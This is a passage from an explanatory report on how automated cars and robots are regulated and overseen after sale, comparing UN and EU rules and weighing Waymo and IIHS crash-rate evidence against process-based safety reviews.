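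- They fit a data recorder. It logs events such as switching the system on or leaving the operating limits, and saves more detailed data around a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.

The monitoring is meant to give an early sign that a vehicle no longer behaves like the one that passed the assessment, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). It should catch changes like the release behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

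UN members adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties, and the legal force depends on which treaty a country has joined.

| Where | Legal effect |
| --- | --- |
| EU, Japan, South Korea and others in the 1958 agreement | Binding once in force and applied; countries recognise each other's approvals |
| United States, Canada and China, in the 1998 agreement only | A template that each country must turn into its own law; no mutual recognition |
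| Australia | A member of the 1958 agreement that does not issue such approvals itself |

The binding version, Regulation 185, is due to take effect in late January 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a regulation is expected to start its national process but can still decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The United States voted in favour, but as of May it had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the UN text.

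### Criticism of the UN rules

Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, disagree about most of the draft, but both object that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and independent assessment, without which a safety case could become paperwork that only its author has checked. The alliance wants more research first, and would meanwhile rely on the looser principle that a vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk. It also opposes review before deployment, partly because, it says, no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in such depth. The alliance has an interest in lighter review, but if it is right about the shortage of expertise, one country's approval may be much less reliable than another's, even though the treaty makes every member accept both.

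The alliance also considers the reporting thresholds too broad. An injury that needs "medical attention" could include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and a minor bump that damages a sensor could require a tow truck and therefore a report. The alliance is right that such incidents are not severe, but a minor bump can have the same cause as a fatal crash. Authorities could reduce the reporting burden by asking for a short report first and the full data only when a pattern appears.

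One dispute over the draft bears directly on the Cruise crash. Automated vehicles were to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed otherwise. The alliance objected that in parts of the United States an agent may take a long time to arrive. A car stopped on a dark highway is dangerous, but so is one that moves without detecting what is underneath it. The rule favors staying stationary, which would have spared the woman in San Francisco her second injury.

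The rules' drafters also acknowledge gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance among the topics the first version does not address, and data storage, in-service reporting and safety cases among those that need improvement. The omission of remote assistance matters because a remote agent gave a wrong answer before one of the school-bus violations in Austin. Consumer Reports wants every incident report to state whether remote staff were involved and whether the vehicle was outside its operating limits.

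Europe also lacks an equivalent of NHTSA. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* complains that no central EU agency collects and investigates crashes involving assisted and automated driving. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described the assessment of such vehicles in use as still only a concept. The reporting duty may therefore take effect before anyone is ready to make good use of the reports.

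### Robots under EU law

Robots have no counterpart to the UN rules. The Machinery Regulation will be the main law for industrial robots in the EU from 20 January 2027.

| | Automated car under UN Regulation 185 | Robot under the EU Machinery Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside check before sale | Audit of safety management and review of the safety case | Assessment by an independent body if self-evolving software performs a safety function |
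| Record | Time-stamped events, with detailed data around a collision | Safety-software versions and interventions for five years; safety decisions of self-evolving systems for one year |
| Reports after sale | Critical and significant occurrences, and regular summaries | Notice to the authorities when a machine presents a risk |

"Self-evolving" is the regulation's term for behaviour that comes from machine learning. It is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before release, as most robot models do. A manufacturer can also use a conventional safeguard for the safety functions instead of the learned model. This is good engineering, but the independent check and the record of safety decisions may then not apply to the model that chooses the robot's movements.

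The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. A deployer that sees a risk must suspend use and inform the provider. The provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access the provider needs.

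An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the start of these duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the political agreement behind the law, the European Parliament and the member states also decided to remove machinery from the Act's direct scope and let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The reporting duties for most industrial robots would then depend on what the Commission adds.

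If the collision on the wet floor happened in a European warehouse in the spring of 2027, the Machinery Regulation would therefore secure only part of the record. The authorities could demand the version of the safety software. They could not demand the braking decision, because that is available only for safeguards that use self-evolving software, and this robot's safeguard is a simple distance rule. The contracts between the five companies would determine whether anyone had kept the wheel data, the old friction value and the simulator version.

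## Does life-cycle oversight reduce harm?

Keeping all these records is only worth the effort if it prevents injuries. If the warehouse robot works for five years without hurting anyone, that is good evidence that it is safe in that warehouse, but not that the assumption register and the contracts made it safe. The aisles may be quiet, or the brake maker may have built excellent brakes without being asked. To credit the oversight, we would need to know how many people a similar robot would have hurt without it.

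Waymo partly accepts this distinction. It says it decides whether a car is safe enough before release, with the help of a safety case, and that its crash statistics are not meant to establish this. But it also says good results build confidence in that process. The results are weak evidence for the process, because they come from one company with no comparison group. Automated driving also removes drunk driving and texting at the wheel, and Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits. These differences would prevent many crashes under almost any form of oversight.

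### Crash rates of driverless cars

The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The intervals in the table are approximate, calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treating the human rate as exact.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by | Approximate 95% interval |
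| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

To compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo used human crash and mileage data from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It did not adjust for the time of day. Differences in reporting are harder to correct, because Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

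Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes that met this test per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

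The IIHS judged the crashes independently, but it took the mileage and most of the crash descriptions from the companies. It also matched the areas being compared less closely than Waymo did. For example, its human figures for San Francisco include Oakland, where Waymo was not operating at the time. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

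Some of the difference in injuries arises because driverless cars often travel empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used reports from all operators to compare the share of crashes that injured somebody. The share was 28 percent for all driverless cars, 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, and 66 percent for cars with human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. They don't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often, and they don't distort counts of airbag deployments, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty cars also benefit the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel out the benefit.

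The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Professional drivers might be a stricter comparison, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on them. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) describes an attempt at such a comparison in New York. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire cars, based on only three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire crashes. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

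Together, the two main studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average driver on similar city streets. They provide much less evidence about other companies and almost none about freeways.

### Deaths, rare faults and new software

Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test.

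A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. When a Waymo car illegally passes a school bus and no child is in the way, the rate does not change. Crash data alone would not have shown the violations that led to the recall query Claims Journal reported in November.

Waymo's figures combine many software versions, so they can't show whether the newest one is safe. If a new release were no better than the average human driver at avoiding serious injuries, it would have about two serious-injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, with a 12 percent chance of having none. Several people could be seriously injured before the statistics revealed the problem.

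### Injuries from robots

There are counts of robot injuries but hardly any injury rates. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Nathan Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that employers sent to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and 23 involved mobile ones.

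These counts are useful for deciding which hazards to look for, such as a robot that starts moving while someone is repairing it. But they don't include how many hours people spent near robots, so nobody can use them to calculate the risk per hour. They also cover mostly conventional robots, from before vision-language-action models reached workplaces.

No one appears to have published an injury rate for humanoid robots. A single employer's injury-free record would be weak evidence of safety. If a company runs 50 humanoids for a year without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 injuries per 100 robots a year, by the rule of three.

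Robots also have no obvious equivalent of the mile for measuring injury rates. In a hypothetical warehouse, 60 workers move a million boxes a year and four get hurt. After the company brings in robots, 20 workers remain, the warehouse moves the same number of boxes, and two workers get hurt. Injuries per box have halved, but the risk per worker has risen from one in 15 to one in 10. A company could truthfully report either figure, so a regulator would have to ask for both.

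The car results do not fill this gap, because robotaxis can be compared with millions of human drivers, whose crashes the police record. A humanoid in a care home lifts, carries and touches people. Its safety record would have to be compared with that of care staff, but few institutions count staff mistakes in these tasks the way the police count crashes.

### The Santa Monica collision

When there are too few events for statistical analysis, companies sometimes compare what the machine did in a single crash with what a simulated human driver would have done. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California.

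NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned into the next street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require her to be taken to a hospital.

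The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't include the impact speed or a comparison with a human driver.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that a fully attentive human driver, according to a model, would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the company's figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph, which could easily be the difference between a bruise and a broken leg.

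The modelled driver builds on research introduced in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), including a method for estimating how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed. The model is a demanding standard in one respect, because the simulated driver is sober and watching the road, which real drivers often aren't.

But the result depends heavily on when the simulated driver brakes. If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s², braking 0.3 seconds later accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph.

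*Illustrative calculation*

| When the modelled human brakes | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| As Waymo's result implies | 14 mph |
| 0.1 seconds sooner | 12 mph |
| 0.2 seconds sooner | 9.5 mph |
| 0.3 seconds sooner | 6 mph |

People's reaction times vary by more than this, so a range of impact speeds would be more informative than a single figure. The comparison also appears to start from the situation the car was already in, but a careful parent who saw a queue of cars outside a school might have been driving at 10 mph before the child appeared. A model of emergency braking can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there, which is probably the more important question.

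The modelled driver is a simulation used as safety evidence, so its assumptions about reaction time, braking force, starting speed and the moment the child became visible belong in a register like any others. Investigators could then rerun the model with different values. Without those runs, Waymo's comparison plausibly suggests that its car did better than a person would have from the same position and speed, but it does not prove that a careful driver would have hit the girl at all.

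### Studies of the oversight itself

There is little direct evidence that safety cases, hazard analyses or independent reviews lower accident rates, but there is better evidence that some of them find problems.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out an independent test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations.

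An outside test can therefore identify an unfit system before it reaches the public. But a system that drives this badly is easy to catch, and the researchers did not compare their findings with what the system's developers would have found. A system as good as Waymo's would be a much harder test of the method.

The closest evidence on hazard analysis in this field is Leveson's account of the water-treatment plant, where a structured search identified 37 warning signs that staff had not been using. Nobody measured whether the plant then had fewer accidents. Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, so a long, well-organised document doesn't show that the review behind it worked. Britain's offshore industry has had to produce safety cases since the Piper Alpha disaster, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate their effect because the regulator, the equipment and the workforce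 changed too.

An audit can also confirm that a process is sound without preventing individual mistakes. Waymo reports that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practices, but in Austin a remote agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

Even a thorough investigation helps only if somebody acts on it. Koopman lists six recommendations on automated driving, going back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. He still values such investigations because they let other companies learn from findings that one company would otherwise keep secret.

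Researchers could run a better study by planting known faults in the designs of 40 robots, having half the teams prepare a safety case while the other half spend the same time on ordinary testing, and counting the faults each group finds. This would show whether preparing a safety case finds more faults than the same time spent on testing, though it would not measure injuries. To study accident rates, a regulator could introduce a requirement at some sites a year before others and compare them.

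### Outcomes or process

Because there is so little direct evidence, people disagree about what regulators should rely on. Some argue for relying on outcomes, because injuries are what matter and a company can produce many documents without preventing any. According to Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state road-safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by saying that these cars should be judged on consistent data from millions of miles, not on one viral video.

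Those who want evidence about the process reply that outcome data arrive too late, because people must be exposed to the machine before there is anything to count, and the next software release partly restarts the count. Koopman argues that regulators should be able to restrict a company that repeatedly fails to correct a dangerous behaviour without waiting for a robotaxi to kill a child. In a reply to a reader, Koopman adds that it will take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale, and that Waymo's results would not apply to other companies even if they were right.

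The journalist David Zipper argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that robotaxis' safety advantage over human drivers remains unproven and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The IIHS study, published six months later, makes Waymo's lower overall crash rate harder to doubt. Deaths are still too rare to compare, so the study doesn't weaken his point about them.

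Much of the disagreement depends on how common the harm is and how long the machine has been in use. An established robotaxi fleet produces plenty of data on minor crashes, and those data should count for more than any document. A humanoid robot in its first month in a care home has no outcome data yet, so the only way to find its risks before they harm residents is to examine how its makers tested it.

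Some measures fall between the two. Koopman suggests a system like the points on a driving licence, under which a company must stop or restrict its cars after a certain number of serious violations. Passing a stopped school bus is an outcome on a real road, but a regulator can count it before anyone gets hurt. The warehouse robot's near misses could serve the same purpose.

Outcome measures also need better data than most companies provide. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the United States has no national rule requiring companies to publish theirs. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for supervised and driverless operation. Robot makers could report the hours their robots operate near people in the same way.

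### What oversight costs

If a machine is safer than the people it replaces, delaying it also causes harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, a review that delays 10 million miles of robotaxi trips would lead to about 31 more injury crashes if people drove those miles instead. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which deploying cars that are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

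This argument holds only if the machine is safer, which the review is supposed to establish. Delaying a driving system that crashes every 330 miles prevents injuries. For robots, the effect of delay also depends on the task. A robot that takes over dangerous lifting may prevent back injuries, so delaying it may leave more workers hurt, but a robot that folds laundry mostly saves time.

Paperwork takes effort away from other safety work. The IIHS researchers first had to reduce 1,692 federal crash records to 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Of the 736 crashes they could use, they judged 78 percent too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. They think reading descriptions one by one will be unsustainable as fleets grow. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, which reduces the work but also removes some minor events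 that might have given an early warning. Recording each crash once, in standard categories, would save effort without losing that information.

Oversight burdens small firms most, because much of its cost is the same however many machines they sell. A hypothetical $500,000 safety case adds $100 to the price of each robot for a company that sells 5,000, but $25,000 for one that sells 20. Small customers may lose out too. Li and colleagues report that robots that can quickly learn a new task are especially useful to small manufacturers, where one machine could fill in for any absent worker.

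It would be better to match the required evidence to the danger, as with event records, than to exempt small firms, because a small firm's robot arm can hit as hard as a large firm's. Suppliers could also provide evidence that many customers can reuse, such as the measured stopping distances of a robot base at several loads. A small firm would then have to test only what it changed and the site where the robot will work.
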